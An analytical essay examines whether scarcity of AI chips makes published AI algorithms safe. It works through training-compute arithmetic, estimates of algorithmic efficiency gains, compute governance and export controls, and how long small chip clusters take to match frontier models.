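# Compute scarcity as the remaining gate once AI algorithms are public

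## The argument that scarce chips make published algorithms safe

Developers build artificial intelligence (AI) systems from data, algorithms and compute, a term for both the calculating work and the specialised chips that do it. Researchers have published much of what they know about the algorithms, but the chips are scarce and expensive. A handful of companies produce them, and the United States restricts their sale to China. Some people conclude that published AI knowledge is fairly harmless because most of its readers lack the hardware to act on it.

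That conclusion matters because nobody can withdraw a training method after publication. Engineers have made most technologies safe by using them, seeing what went wrong and fixing it. Regulators ground an aircraft type after a crash, and drug companies withdraw a medicine, but this works only as long as somebody can contain the mistake. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) call this the "copy problem", because once readers have downloaded a paper, they can copy and reshare it at almost no cost, even if the host deletes the original. Their historical example is RSA, an encryption algorithm that the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s.

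*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that a government could act just before a dangerous method is published. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists fifteen developments that could take away governments' ability to restrain AI, and he rates continued algorithmic progress "almost impossible" to reverse. He also finds no clear points of no return. Nobody knows what a model will be able to do until someone trains it, so a method's danger may become clear only after thousands of people have the paper.

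In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American "reasoning" model of the day on tests of science, mathematics and programming. Lawfare reported that DeepSeek published the finished model with a detailed paper on how to make one like it, a practice that the leading American companies, except Meta, had largely dropped. Those companies' secrecy slows the spread of new methods but does not affect methods that are already public.

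Optimists accept all this, but reply that a method is a set of instructions, which do nothing until somebody runs them on chips. Governments can count, track and withhold chips.

### From a published method to a working model

An algorithm here means the design of a neural network plus the procedure for training it. The network transforms its input by multiplying it with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Before training, these numbers are random and the network is useless. During training, a program feeds the network text in small chunks called tokens (about four characters of English each), compares the network's guess at the next token with the real one, and shifts every weight slightly so that the guess would have been better. After trillions of tokens, the weights encode whatever the model can do. They can be stored in a file, and Barnett puts the largest openly available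 ones at around a terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk.

Inference is running a finished model to get answers or actions from it. It does not change the weights and takes far less compute per token than training.

Developers measure computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. They measure a training run in total FLOP and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. No single chip could finish a large run in a lifetime, so developers connect thousands of them into a cluster that works as one machine. Because the chips have to exchange results constantly, a cluster usually sits in one building.

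Someone who has only the paper therefore still has to train the model, while someone who has the weights does not. The optimists' reply is much stronger in the first case than in the second, and its supporters do not always distinguish between these cases.

### Who makes the argument

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American company behind the Claude models, makes this argument bluntly. Talent, data and algorithms all matter, the company writes, but "each of those inputs is irrelevant if the compute is insufficient". It argues that clever methods don't make up for missing hardware, because better algorithms multiply the compute a developer already has, so a developer with many chips gains more from a new method than one with few. Finding the next method also takes compute, because researchers have to run experiments. After training, a company needs still more chips to serve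 its customers.

Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers whose chip supply it wants Washington to cut. It writes about which country leads in AI and does not claim that publication is harmless. It objects to Chinese developers releasing the weights of capable models, because users can then strip out the safeguards. RAND, an American policy research institute, makes a milder case in *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). It argues that leadership in computing power is one of the best tools the United States has against Chinese AI ambitions, as part of a broader strategy, but it also reports that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months.

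Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the argument to defend open publication in December 2023, when the company was releasing the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download. Asked about terrorists and rogue states, he answered that they would need "2,000 GPUs somewhere that nobody can detect", along with money and talent. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip on which most AI runs.) Business Insider (2023) reported the remark, which first appeared in *Wired*. The argument applies to people who want to train their own model, but it is a weak defence of open weights, because their users don't need to train anything.

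Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, makes a more careful version of the argument. In 2024, Time reported, he wrote that institutions with more compute would be able to check bad actors with less if everyone had similar models. He repeated the point in August 2026 in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, writing that society's defenders "will also have more compute" and will get more intelligence out of the same models. In the same essay he clearly states the position that knowledge should be released and hardware restricted, opposing limits on open models while backing American export controls on chips.

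Zuckerberg's argument requires only that the defender have good intentions and more chips than the attacker. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry, a US policy specialist, told Time that not all "large actors" are benevolent. Zuckerberg's own essay also imagines an AI system that improves itself and gets 100 times or more intelligence out of each gigawatt of power, so that a small fraction of the world's hardware outweighs all the rest. If algorithms can do that, a lead in chips is worth much less than his argument requires.

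These people want different things, but the reply they share needs five premises:

1. Strong models take a very large amount of compute to train.
2. The amount stays large as methods improve.
3. No cheaper route goes round it, such as copying a model or learning from its answers.
4. Using a finished model also takes scarce chips.
5. Governments can control who gets the chips.

Together, the three claims about training are meant to show that someone who has read the literature still can't produce a strong model. If any of them fails, someone with a few hundred chips might be able to, whether because the compute requirement fell or because there was a way around it. The claim about use is a fallback in case someone gets the weights anyway. The other claims all depend on control of the chips, because a huge compute requirement doesn't stop anyone who can buy or rent enough hardware to meet it.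 Critics have challenged several of these points at once. Brookings, writing about DeepSeek, pointed to a black market in chips, remote access to computers in other countries, and the pressure that scarcity itself puts on Chinese companies to find more efficient methods.

The argument also depends on who might misuse the algorithms. A requirement of 2,000 chips may be out of reach for a terrorist cell and is a minor purchase for a state. LeCun mentioned terrorists and rogue states together, but no single chip threshold could be right for both.

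### How much compute a training run takes

A simple rule gives the training compute of a language model to within a few tens of per cent:

*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

*TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models for satellite images, explains where the 6 comes from. Most of the computation in these networks consists of multiplying inputs by large tables of weights. For each token, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass, which produces the network's prediction, takes 2 FLOP per weight. The backward pass then calculates how the error would change with the layer's inputs, which is needed to adjust earlier layers, and how it would change with the layer's weights. Each of these calculations takes another 2 FLOP per weight, bringing the total to 6 FLOP per weight per token.

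The rule slightly underestimates compute. In *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024), a fuller count for three sizes of Llama 2, an earlier Meta model, is 12 to 20% higher. The rule also needs adjusting for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. *UberWeb* (2026) counts only the active weights for these models. Trinity Large, for instance, has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for each token, so its total for 17 trillion training tokens is 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

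Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, which adds to the compute needed. The model writes many attempts at a problem, and the training program strengthens whatever led to good ones. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to write each attempt, another for a reference copy of the model to score it, and then an ordinary training step. Each forward pass takes 2 FLOP per weight per token, so the total is about 10, compared with 6 for an ordinary training step alone.

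Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released with open weights in July 2024, is a good worked case because the inputs are public. It is a dense model, meaning that every weight works on every token, and it has 405 billion of them. Meta reports more than 15 trillion training tokens and more than 16,000 H100s, the standard Nvidia data-centre chip of the time. A case study on the personal site of ttsugriy has the finer figures, 15.6 trillion tokens and 16,384 chips. So:

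*6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP*

Meta's technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives the same total for the training budget. Nvidia's figure for training this model on one sequence of 8,192 tokens is 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, 9% more than the rule gives.

Converting the total into training time requires the speed of the chips. NVIDIA rates the H100 at 989 trillion FLOP per second, or roughly 10¹⁵, in the 16-bit number format common in training. Real clusters fall far short of this peak because chips wait for data and for one another. If they reach 35% of it, 16,000 H100s would need about 80 days. Eight H100s, the usual number in one server, would need about 430 years, even if they had enough memory to train a model of this size, which they do not.

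The assumed 35% use rate matches Meta's model card, which reports 30.84 million chip-hours for the 405B model. That is 78 days on 16,384 chips, and dividing the FLOP total by the chip-hours gives a use rate of almost exactly 35%. The case study by ttsugriy gives a training time of about 54 days, which would require the chips to run at half their peak speed the whole time. The chip-hours make 78 days more likely for the whole job.

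Other models' training totals range from far below Llama's to far above it. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists OpenAI's GPT-3 at 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP and Google's PaLM at 2.5 × 10²⁴. The research institute Epoch AI estimates about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. The times in the table assume H100s running at 35% of peak.

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 16,000 H100s | Time on eight H100s |
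|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 16 hours | 3.6 years |
| PaLM | 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 5 days | 28 years |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 80 days | 430 years |
| Grok 4 (estimate) | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2.8 years | 5,700 years |

A developer would need about 180,000 H100s to finish a training run of Grok 4's size in three months. Barnett's range for a frontier model, one of the strongest of its time, is 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs. The two figures are roughly consistent because newer chips are faster than the H100. If LeCun's 2,000 GPUs were H100s, they would provide about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in three months, one seventh of what Llama 3.1 405B took and seventeen times what GPT-3 took.

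Training compute doubled about every six months from GPT-3 to Grok 4, and Sastry and colleagues report the same pace for notable models since 2010. Performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from spending more on bigger clusters. Developers had reason to spend more because researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as parameters, data and compute increase, a pattern called a scaling law. Companies probably would not have increased training compute more than a thousandfold in five years if they could have achieved the same results cheaply.

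The table, however, records how much compute developers chose to use on the best model they could make. The optimists' reply depends instead on the least compute that would have produced the same abilities. Someone who wants a model as good as GPT-3 today has no reason to repeat GPT-3's training run, because the compute needed to match a given model falls every year.

The history of GPT-3 gives this argument some support. OpenAI described the model's design in a 2020 paper, but according to Sastry and colleagues, the first groups to reproduce it either had large amounts of compute themselves or had large grants from others who did. For a while, at least, access to compute limited who could use the published method.

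The hardware needed to run a model depends on how many weights it has and hardly at all on how long it trained. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 16,000 chips, but NVIDIA advertises that it fits in a single server with eight H200s, a later chip with more memory. Developers can widen this gap between training and running by training a small model for longer. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B has 8 billion parameters, about a twentieth as many as GPT-3, yet by the 6 × parameters × tokens rule its training took 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, over five times as much as GPT-3's. Anyone who downloads the weights benefits from that training for free. A single copy on one server can't serve millions of users, though, and Sastry and colleagues note that most AI computing already goes to inference because popular services answer so many requests.

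Chips are also only one part of what a developer needs. Somebody has to collect, clean and filter the training data, and 15.6 trillion tokens is around 60 trillion characters of text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* credits the improvement over Llama 2 mainly to better and more varied data and to more training, with only small changes to an already standard network design. Training also takes money. At an assumed rent of $2.50 per chip-hour, Meta's 30.84 million chip-hours would cost about $77 million, before any salaries, failed experiments or trial runs. Developers also need practical skills that published methods seldom teach, such as how to keep a large cluster running. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, picked out a passage from Meta's paper that describes some of the difficulties. Throughput rose and fell by 1 to 2% over the day as afternoon heat slowed the chips, and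 the data centre's power draw swung by tens of megawatts when tens of thousands of GPUs paused or started together.

A lack of engineers might hold back a criminal group as much as a lack of chips, but China's leading companies already have the engineers. Anthropic, which has an incentive to play down its rivals, says these companies have world-class talent, plenty of data and cheap energy, and that a lack of compute holds them back.

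### Why chips are easier to govern than algorithms

Sastry and colleagues give the fullest account of why a government could control compute at all, and they rest it on four properties.

A large training cluster is detectable because it holds tens of thousands of chips and draws tens of megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American homes. By one estimate, 20,000 H100s use more than 25 megawatts before cooling and networking. The buildings can cover several football fields, and anyone putting one up needs permits and a power connection. But satellite pictures don't show what the computers inside a building are doing, most large data centres hold ordinary servers, and a determined state could build underground. An inspector would also need reports from the owners.

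Unlike a published paper, compute is finite and excludable, the economists' term for something an owner can keep from others. Anyone who wants to use an AI chip must possess it or rent time on it, and whoever holds the chip can cut the user off, if necessary by unplugging it. While one developer uses a chip, no one else can.

Compute can be measured, because officials can count chips and manufacturers publish their speed, memory and bandwidth. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, relied on such measurements. It required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and any cluster able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, no publicly known model had reached the first threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released less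 than two years after the order, was trained with five times that many operations.

The supply chain is also concentrated, so a government that wants to restrict chips has only a few companies to deal with. The Taiwanese company TSMC held about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and are made only by the Dutch company ASML. Nvidia designs over 90% of data-centre GPUs. New competitors cannot appear quickly, since the lithography machines alone took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

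Sastry and colleagues score the other ingredients of AI in the same way:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The paper's scores are judgements, and some are debatable. For example, a finished model is moderately excludable while its owner guards it but hardly excludable once its weights are on the internet. The contrast between compute and algorithms is hard to dispute, however. A Just Security article opposing American export bans on AI software likewise argues that public information would probably still reach people barred from it.

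Sastry and colleagues do not claim that scarce chips make publication safe. They point out that some specialised models need little compute but could still be dangerous, that better algorithms and faster chips gradually weaken any fixed compute threshold, and that there is an incentive to smuggle chips. They also want governments to leave small-scale computing alone, which would leave whatever people can do with a few chips unmonitored.

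Barnett accepts nearly all of their claims about hardware but draws the opposite conclusion about research. He proposes that states agree on a ceiling for training compute, move large clusters into monitored data centres and track every new chip. He would also restrict research that makes AI more capable in general or that helps developers spread a training run over many small sites. He argues that a ceiling works only while training a dangerous model takes more compute than the ceiling allows. Unrestricted publication keeps reducing the compute needed, and in the extreme case he considers, one consumer graphics card would be enough.

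## How the computing needed for a given ability falls

The argument from scarce chips holds only if training a strong model still takes a lot of compute as methods improve. For the abilities that researchers have followed over several years, the compute needed fell quickly. Training a program to label photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of rented computing to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) starts from cases like these and builds a simple model of who gets an ability and when.

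### The access effect and the performance effect

The model converts money into performance in two steps. A developer spends *i* dollars on computing, and the hardware on the market determines how many FLOP the money buys. That conversion is f_h. The training method then turns the FLOP into performance, and that conversion is f_a. Together they give

*p = f_a(f_h(i))*

where *p* is the performance of the finished model. Both conversions improve over time. Chipmakers raise f_h, because each generation of chips does more calculation per dollar, and researchers raise f_a. Export controls work against f_h, since a buyer who can't get good chips legally pays more for each FLOP or goes without. They do nothing to an f_a that is already in print.

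The three researchers use "performance" for something directly measurable, such as the error a model makes when it predicts text, and "capability" for what people care about, such as whether the model can write working code. Performance rises smoothly with compute, but a capability may appear rather suddenly once performance passes some level.

Any improvement in f_h or f_a has two effects, which always occur together. The access effect lowers the spending needed to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect raises the performance that a given budget can buy. On a graph with spending on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical axis, the whole curve moves up and to the left.

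Pilz and colleagues describe how improving compute efficiency affects three kinds of developer: a large investor that pushes the frontier, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual or small research group. At the start, none of them can train a model with some capability X. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches X first, then the company, and eventually the individual or small group. By then the large investor is far beyond X.

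As an invented example, suppose X costs $1 billion at the start, and the large investor can spend $500 million, the company $5 million and the individual $50,000. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the improvement in compute per dollar at about 1.5-fold a year and uses a cautious 3-fold for algorithms, so the cost of X falls 4.5-fold a year. The large investor can afford it after about half a year, the company after three and a half years and the individual after six and a half. When the company can first afford X, the large investor's $500 million buys 100 times as much training as X requires, because its budget is still 100 times the company's.

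In practice, leaders' budgets also grow, by about 2.5-fold a year according to *From AGI to ASI*. If the large investor's budget grows at that rate while the company's stays fixed, the gap between them widens from 100-fold to about 2,500-fold in three and a half years, but the company still gets X on the same day.

The model also assumes that better methods reach everyone equally and that developers must train a system to get an ability. Its creators point out that neither is true in practice. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Such secrecy slows the access effect, because a follower may have to work with an older f_a. Developers can also get an ability without training anything if someone releases or steals the weights, and released weights make the access effect irrelevant.

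### Estimates of the yearly fall

The speed of the access effect depends mainly on f_a, because algorithms have improved faster than chips. Researchers measure algorithmic progress as the factor by which the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year. Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60, so the compute barrier could last for years or only months. The estimates differ largely because the researchers held different things fixed.

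The usual reference is *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how much compute it took to reach a given accuracy in predicting text. They counted only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reports that the compute required halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year (interval 1.8 to 6.3), usually rounded to 3. RAND's figure is nearly the same, at eight months per halving.

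Few people want a model just to predict text, however. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore looked at test scores. Any single test soon becomes too easy to tell new models apart, so they fitted 179 models and 38 tests to one scale, on which a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the test's difficulty. They then separated the contribution of compute from that of algorithms:

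*C = k ln(F) + b*

Here C is a model's capability on the common scale and F is its training compute. The slope k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. Estimating k requires models that differ in size but share a method and data. The team found enough data for three such families, each a generation of Meta's Llama with four models. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A year of better algorithms therefore raised capability as much as multiplying training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

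The estimate of a 6-fold yearly fall is fragile because it depends heavily on k. Estimating k from the first two Llama generations gives yearly falls of 5-fold and 4-fold, while Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold. Including statistical uncertainty, the range is 1-fold to 50-fold. When k is low, extra compute improves a model only a little, so the formula attributes the improvement to algorithms instead. Ho and colleagues trust the Llama 3.1 figure least but saw no strong reason to drop it. Their central estimate rose to 9-fold when they tracked the models with the best algorithms rather than the most capable models.

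They also left out models they knew had been distilled, meaning trained on the outputs of a stronger model. A distilled model's compute total omits the compute used to train the stronger one, so including distilled models would make the algorithms look more efficient than they are. The exclusion makes sense for measuring progress in algorithms, but a follower who wants a strong model with little compute has no reason to avoid distillation.

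### The 60-fold estimate and its critics

The top of Barnett's range comes from Scher, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who in December 2025 tried to measure what followers achieve. Scher took a series of score levels on an index of ten benchmarks, listed the models that had set a new record for reaching each level with the least training compute, and drew a line through each level's records. The data run from 2023 to 2025 and include distilled models and the gains from post-training, the later training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant or a reasoner. The median fall across score levels was 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to the levels with more data was 57-fold a year, or roughly 60-fold.

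For example, Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B, which took an eleventh as much computing to train and scored higher when it could reason at length. At that pace, the computing needed would fall nearly 50-fold in a year.

One critic took the spread of yearly falls at single score levels, from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, as a sign that the method was unreliable. The critic also suspected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 had inflated the estimate, because their developers had used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods and later models that matched them therefore looked unusually efficient. When Scher repeated the calculation without those two models, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew the explanation about the two models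 but still thought the drop was large for removing only two, and preferred the median.

Some objections are harder to answer. Developers tune newer models to popular tests, and test questions leak into training data over time, so later models look somewhat better than they are. Reasoning models also get part of their score from writing much longer answers, which shifts some of the computing from training to use. The newer Qwen model wrote about seven times as much text on the index as the older one. Scher replies that running a model costs little compared with a determined attacker's budget. That is plausible for a single attack, but less so for anything that needs thousands of copies working at once.

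Even the critic agreed that 3-fold was too low for followers. For the year from September 2025, the critic forecast that the computing needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold, and Scher forecast 20-fold. Ho and colleagues had tried a similar direct method in an appendix. Their estimates ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median around 10-fold, and they considered the method unreliable too.

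The follower's rate is the relevant one for judging who can build what, because a follower will use every shortcut available. The 3-fold figure leaves out gains made after pretraining. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the switch from ordinary to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. The 60-fold figure depends heavily on a few score levels with erratic data. A figure between 6-fold and 20-fold seems the most defensible for recent years. It may be too high as a forecast, because developers can switch to reasoning models only once, and nobody knows whether another change of that size is coming.

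### Whether small developers get the full benefit

All these rates assume that a better method helps every developer by the same factor. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption by training small models with and without the main innovations of 2012 to 2023. The 2024 paper implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient over those years. In the small models, the tested innovations gave a combined gain of less than 10-fold, and the total stayed under 100-fold even with an allowance for those the team could not test.

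They attribute most of the missing gain to changes that become more valuable as training runs grow. The most important was replacing the LSTM, an older design that processes text one step at a time, with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. At a lenient target for prediction error, the Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM. At a stricter target, which takes a bigger run to reach, it needed 29 times less. Extending the trend to the typical size of training runs in 2023 gives a 352-fold gain. A better rule for dividing compute between more parameters and more data adds another 3.7-fold gain at that scale, but almost nothing in small runs.

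Including the gains that do not depend on scale, the total is about 3,400-fold, still short of 22,000. Tadepalli calculates that the gains that help developers of every size amount to only about 9% a year. On this evidence, better hardware may have mattered more than better algorithms for someone with very few chips.

The finding corrects the yearly rates, but it relies on long extrapolation. The largest network in the experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3, and the study stops at 2023, before most of the progress in post-training. The finding also applies less to medium-sized developers than it first seems to. The study's 2023 budget is 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which a cluster of 750 H100s could exceed more than a hundredfold in three months. Such a cluster is large enough to benefit from Transformers and everything else on the list, so the correction applies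 mainly to a hobbyist with one server.

Future methods might need even larger runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which a new algorithm helps only developers with enough compute to exploit it, so progress stops soon after compute stops growing. It also suggests that researchers facing a lasting shortage might turn to improving small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Past progress favoured large runs partly because researchers had ever larger clusters.

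### How long until 750 chips are enough

A yearly rate makes it possible to estimate how long a hardware barrier lasts. If a capability takes C0 FLOP to train today, and the requirement falls by a factor *a* each year, it reaches a lower level C1 after

*t = ln(C0 / C1) / ln(a)*

years. Let C0 be 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimate for Grok 4. Let the follower have 750 H100s, a number that also serves as a limit in US export rules. Running for 90 days at 35% of their peak speed, they perform

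*750 × 989 trillion × 0.35 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP*

so the requirement has to fall about 250-fold. The table also gives the result for LeCun's 2,000 GPUs, if they are H100s, and for a single server with eight. Those need falls of 93-fold and 23,000-fold.

| Yearly fall in compute | Years until 2,000 H100s suffice | Years until 750 H100s suffice | Years until eight H100s suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
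| 3-fold (text prediction, pretraining only) | 4.1 | 5.0 | 9.2 |
| 6-fold (test scores, no distilled models) | 2.5 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 16-fold (followers, median) | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 60-fold (followers, weighted average) | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, so the column for 750 chips gives dates between late 2026 and the middle of 2030. A rate between 6 and 20 puts the date in 2027 or 2028.

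Because the formula takes a logarithm, large differences in hardware turn into modest differences in time. Halving a follower's chips delays it by ln(2)/ln(*a*) years, or about seven and a half months at a 3-fold yearly fall and three months at 16-fold. The follower can make up the whole delay by extending the run from 90 days to 180. The rate *a* matters more than the exact size of the cluster, and it is the quantity researchers know least well. Tadepalli, studying the different question of whether AI systems could speed up AI research without extra chips, attributes 45% of the uncertainty in the answer to *a*.

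The example also relies on several simplifications. It assumes a constant yearly fall, although progress may come in jumps. It also assumes the follower has the best methods in use anywhere, which is unlikely if frontier companies keep theirs secret. It counts the compute for one successful run, but not for the failed runs and experiments before it or for any stronger model whose answers the follower trains on. All of these simplifications make the follower look faster than it would be.

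Other simplifications may make the estimated wait too long. The estimate assumes the follower keeps the same H100s throughout, though it might replace them with faster chips. Grok 4 may also have used more compute than its abilities required, as Scher's critics thought xAI's models did. If a more efficient developer could have matched it with 10²⁶ FLOP, the wait at a 6-fold rate would be almost eleven months shorter. The two slowest rates also fit the starting figure poorly, because they come from work on the compute of pretraining or of a single final run, while Grok 4 used a lot of compute on post-training. "Matching" Grok 4 means getting the same benchmark scores, and a follower's model with those scores might be worse at real work.

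The column for eight chips is the least reliable. A 23,000-fold fall is about as large as the one the 2024 paper found for all of 2012 to 2023, and the scale experiments suggest that the smallest developers see far less of any such gain. Eight H100s probably won't train a model like Grok 4 within six years, though a few hundred probably will unless progress slows sharply.

The fall in required computing also undermines Barnett's proposed ceiling on training compute. Officials could keep lowering the ceiling for large, monitored clusters, but that wouldn't stop training on small, unmonitored ones.

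### The price of running a model

The price of using a model with a given ability has also fallen, while the price of using the best models has risen. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected prices for running models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. The price of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Over the same period, the price of running frontier models on such tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were bigger and wrote longer chains of reasoning.

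Only part of the fall comes from algorithms. To remove the effect of companies cutting prices to compete, the team looked at models with open weights, then divided out the improvement in hardware. That left an algorithmic gain of about 3-fold a year. On one test of graduate-level science questions, Tadepalli puts the gain at 3.2-fold, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8, and warns that this figure comes from a small set of models over a short time. It is close to the pretraining rate and well below Scher's 60-fold, which is a modest reason to doubt that training compute is falling that fast.

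Training compute and running compute are also partly interchangeable. By one estimate that Tadepalli cites, a developer who uses 10 to 100 times more compute in training can cut the compute needed for each later use about tenfold. Some of the fall in running prices therefore comes from heavier training, and that part is not evidence that a newcomer could make the same model more cheaply.

### What a lead in chips protects

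Optimists can accept all of this and still argue, as Anthropic and Zuckerberg do, that leaders gain from efficiency too. They are right that leaders keep their relative position. In the example with invented budgets, the large investor kept its hundredfold advantage through every improvement, and if better methods work best at large scale, its advantage grows.

But the formula for *t* depends on the follower's compute, the original requirement and the rate of progress, not on the leader's compute. The follower reaches the level of Grok 4 on the same date whether the frontier is by then 100 times or 2,500 times further on. If that level includes a dangerous ability, the follower has it however far ahead the leader is. Pilz and colleagues, whose model is the source of the reply, reach the same conclusion. They expect large investors to discover dangerous abilities first and everyone else to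 acquire them later, and they want governments to prepare for a world in which such abilities are widely available.

Whether a relative lead is enough depends on what the ability is used for. Traders compete directly, so a slightly faster system can take most of the profit. In cybersecurity, a company with a stronger model may be able to find and repair weaknesses before attackers with weaker models exploit them. A lead looks less useful in biology. Even a very good protein-prediction model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat worse one, and any cure it did find would still have to be tested and manufactured. In such a case, the harm depends on what the attacker can do, and the defender's lead in benchmark scores does little to reduce it.

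The defender also needs time to use its lead, and it may not know that the lead is already shrinking. The compute needed for an ability starts to fall when the first model reaches that ability, whether or not anyone has noticed.

The specialised models that Sastry and colleagues worry about may never have needed much computing to train. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly three thousand times less than GPT-3. By the arithmetic above, eight H100s could do that training in about ten hours. AlphaFold is a research tool, but Pilz and colleagues mention it because similar models could help somebody design a pathogen.

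The relative lead can shrink when performance has a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra compute now barely improves the leader's results, while each improvement in efficiency still brings smaller developers closer. Ceilings can also be practical. A voice-control system that listens for a fixed list of commands does not become more useful when it gets better at recognising rare words.

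Misuse may have practical ceilings of the same kind. Once a model can reliably do the one thing an attacker needs, a model ten times better adds little. It may add little for the defender too, if both sides are near the limit of what the task allows. The defender, with more chips, could still run more copies of its model, or faster ones. That helps with work such as scanning every program on a network for flaws, but much less if a single successful attack can do the damage.

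## Whether developers with few chips can find or copy better algorithms

The compute needed for a given ability falls because researchers find better methods, but Anthropic points out that finding them also takes chips. Someone with an idea for a new network design has to train one model with the change and one without it, compare the two, and usually repeat the test at a larger size. Optimists can therefore add that a chip shortage slows the discovery of new methods as well as their use.

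AI companies' use of compute seems to support them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors, cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its 2024 research compute for final training runs and 90% for experiments and for training that never reached a product. Estimates for Chinese companies give similar ratios.

### What 36 published methods cost to find

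A year before *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2025) tried to measure how much compute researchers had needed to develop the methods in use. His paper, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, lists 36 pretraining innovations that Meta used for Llama 3 or DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3, its main model of late 2024. He chose these models because they were among the best open ones at release and their developers had described the training in detail. For each innovation, he calculated the total compute used by all the models trained for the paper that introduced it, and noted how fast the researchers' hardware was.

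The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. Eight newer H100s running at 35% of their peak speed could repeat all the experiments in about four hours.

Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of FLOP. Most of these were ways to get the same mathematical result with less memory or less waiting, so developers could test them without training a whole model. Some still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. For example, developing one method of splitting a model across chips used the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

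Barnett then asked which of the innovations researchers could still have developed under a legal limit on compute. Capping each project at the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a cap of eight H100s. He concludes that such caps would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states, which probably have enough hardware already.

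The result for eight H100s is based on incomplete data, because Barnett could find hardware figures for only 23 of the 36 innovations, and most of the compute-intensive ones are among the other 13. Nine of the 23 needed more than eight H100s. Ten of the other 13 took more than 10²² FLOP, and if all ten also needed more than eight H100s, the cap would have ruled out 19 of the 36, which is still about half.

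Barnett's figures for all 36 innovations add up to about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 4% of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. A developer with 750 H100s could do that much computing in under ten weeks.

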